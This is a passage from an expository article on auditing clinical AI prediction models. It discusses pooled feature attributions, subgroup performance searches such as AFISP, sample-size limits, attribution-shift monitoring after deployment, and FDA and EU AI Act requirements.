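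Hospitals should therefore find such faults before deployment and not rely on the bedside doctor to catch them. An auditor has time to examine thousands of patients, change inputs and rerun the model, while a doctor has to make a decision about one patient. The study doesn't show that pooled attributions would have exposed the bias, because it tested only heatmaps for single patients. A table of errors by age would have been enough to expose it. If 30% of patients over 80 have pneumonia and the model flags every patient over 80, 70% of those alarms are false.

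### Searching for poor performance instead

Age is an obvious trait to check, but a model may fail in a group that nobody has thought of. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, present a search method called AFISP, which works in three steps:

1. Estimate each patient's expected prediction error from chosen characteristics, and select the patients with the highest values.
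2. Learn short if-then rules that describe these patients, using up to three characteristics per rule.
3. Keep the rules whose groups have an AUC significantly below a chosen minimum, after correcting for the number of tests.

They tested it on a model that predicts deterioration outside intensive care, using 60,998 admissions to five Johns Hopkins hospitals and 91 characteristics, mostly chronic conditions. The model's overall AUC was 0.986. The minimum acceptable AUC was set at 0.944, that of a simpler model, and the search found 13 groups below it. The AUC was lowest, at 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.84), for 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. The smallest group had 306 patients, so these findings are much less fragile than the FairLens finding, which was based on a group of 16.

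An exhaustive search of 34,716 groups found 748 with poor performance, including all 13 that AFISP found. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily, so AFISP's shorter list is easier to review, but it is less complete. In simulations with one planted bad group, AFISP found it in 83% of trials and the exhaustive search in 95%.

Some of the gaps may reflect case mix, as they may for the oldest patients in Boston. But when Subbaswamy and colleagues added training data from the worst group, the AUC for that group rose, so at least part of that gap came from a fault they could correct. The method can't find a group that is missing from the test data.

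Searches for poor performance also need enough patients who had the outcome. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested each step of an audit on synthetic patients, for whom the true cause of every disparity was known. It measured disparity as the larger of the gaps between groups in the share of true cases flagged and in the share of false alarms. Between age groups, disparity averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. However, with about 30 cases in the smallest age group, the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the result doesn't show that the model was fair by age.

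Reliably detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 330 cases in the smaller group, according to one sample-size formula. The Los Angeles test set has 83 deaths. Even if these were split almost evenly between two groups, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 points or more. Every patient has attributions, including survivors, so an auditor can compare average attributions between groups with far fewer deaths.

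KAISEN also tests why a disparity arises by replacing the values of suspected inputs with those of a reference group and measuring how much the predictions change. With the right inputs, the test identified the cause in all 144 cases. With unrelated inputs, it failed in all 48, finding no material disparity in 36 and attributing the disparity to faulty outcome labels in the other 12. Nothing in the output indicated that the auditor had chosen the wrong inputs. Pooled attributions could help auditors choose which inputs to test, though Roy and colleagues did not try this.

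Performance searches have a blind spot of their own, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes. Test data often contain the same misleading signals as the training data, so accuracy stays high. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of X-ray networks that were trained to detect pneumonia but also learned to recognise the hospital system, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. The two kinds of audit therefore find different faults:

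| Fault | Pooled attributions | Search for poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the predicted risk because of better care | Visible if plotted against the input | Missed, because the predictions match the records |
| Poor ranking of patients with anaemia and lung disease | May look normal | Found, given enough cases |
| Reliance on a hospital code | Visible if the code is an input | Missed if the test data come from the same hospitals |
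| Errors in a group missing from the test data | Missed | Missed |

An auditor can also combine the two. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends calculating the mean and standard deviation of the leading contributions separately for true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct all-clears. This would add the false alarms that the Danish ranking left out. The checklist also says that disproportionately high importance for age or race could indicate bias. That is a reason to check the error rates before concluding that the model is unfair, as the oxygen sensor example showed.

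### After deployment

Once a model is in use, a hospital can compare its attributions for current patients with those from the development data. This comparison does not require patient outcomes, which is the appeal of the approach in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) shows that attributions can reveal a change that does not appear in the predictions. Its example is a model that adds two inputs. The first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2 in the development data, and these ranges are swapped in the new data.

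The distribution of predictions is identical in both datasets, so a hospital that monitored only the predictions would see no change. With the development data as background, however, the first input's mean SHAP value rises from 0 to +1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. For a single patient, the prediction can't change without at least one attribution changing too, provided the base value stays the same, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.

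Attributions can shift without the model failing. If the model and the background stay fixed, exact SHAP values can change only because the inputs have changed, which may reflect different patients, new treatment habits or a new way of recording data. If the share of patients on antibiotics in the earlier example rose from 20% to 40%, the mean attribution would rise from 0 to +0.20, yet the predictions could be as accurate as before. Each treated patient would still have an attribution of 0.80, which would show that only prescribing had changed.

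A model can also fail without any shift in its attributions. Suppose a new treatment that isn't among the inputs halves mortality. If the patients' recorded values stay the same, so do the predictions and attributions, but the model now predicts twice the true risk. The hospital can detect this only by comparing predictions with outcomes, which in intensive care it usually learns within days or weeks. Even when attributions do shift, they therefore give only slightly earlier warning than outcomes.

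Monitoring outcomes is also difficult. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that compared error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, in batches of 1,200 patients. At the middle of three alarm settings, it detected 40 of 48 planted deteriorations after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and it raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed deteriorations came from another. A hospital therefore needs to set the alarm threshold using its own patients rather than copy one from elsewhere, and to use a shift in attributions as a prompt to check the data and outcomes sooner.

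### What regulators ask for

According to the University of Michigan in 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour and colleagues' results cast doubt on that approach, because participants could review the heatmaps and still became less accurate. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance by patient subgroup. Several of AFISP's developers work at the FDA, but AFISP is a research method that the agency does not require.

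The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give users enough information to interpret the output. Where appropriate, this includes the system's performance for specific groups of people. The EU has since postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Neither the Act nor the FDA's draft calls for pooled attributions. A supplier could submit them as supporting evidence, but they would not replace performance figures for each group.

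### Explanations as grounds for trust

Lauritsen and colleagues argue that explanations help doctors act on warnings. A doctor who sees a high warning score knows that something is wrong, but can respond to the specific problem only after working out which measurements raised the score. Ho and colleagues add that pooled matrices let clinicians compare a model's behaviour with what they know about a disease. Neither study tested whether explanations help doctors recognise a bad model.

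*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, is the best-known case against relying on explanations for trust. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify trust in decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough testing on data from inside and outside the developing hospital as a more direct way to justify trust, and caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. The results of Jabbour and colleagues support their argument about individual decisions.

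Pooled attributions avoid part of this objection, because an auditor uses them to examine the model as a whole and can follow up anything odd. But people are still easily convinced by a plausible list, as the Los Angeles comparisons with textbooks showed. The explanations may also fit some patient groups less well than others.

Such an audit can give a hospital stronger reasons to distrust a model than to trust it. If a priest's visit or a palliative-care code ranks near the top, the auditor can change that input, rerun the model and confirm the problem within minutes. One dangerous rule was enough to keep the pneumonia networks out of use. Finding nothing suspicious in the ranking is much weaker evidence and can't prove that a model is safe, because a fault may affect too few patients or be spread over too many inputs to stand out, or it may cancel out in the average.
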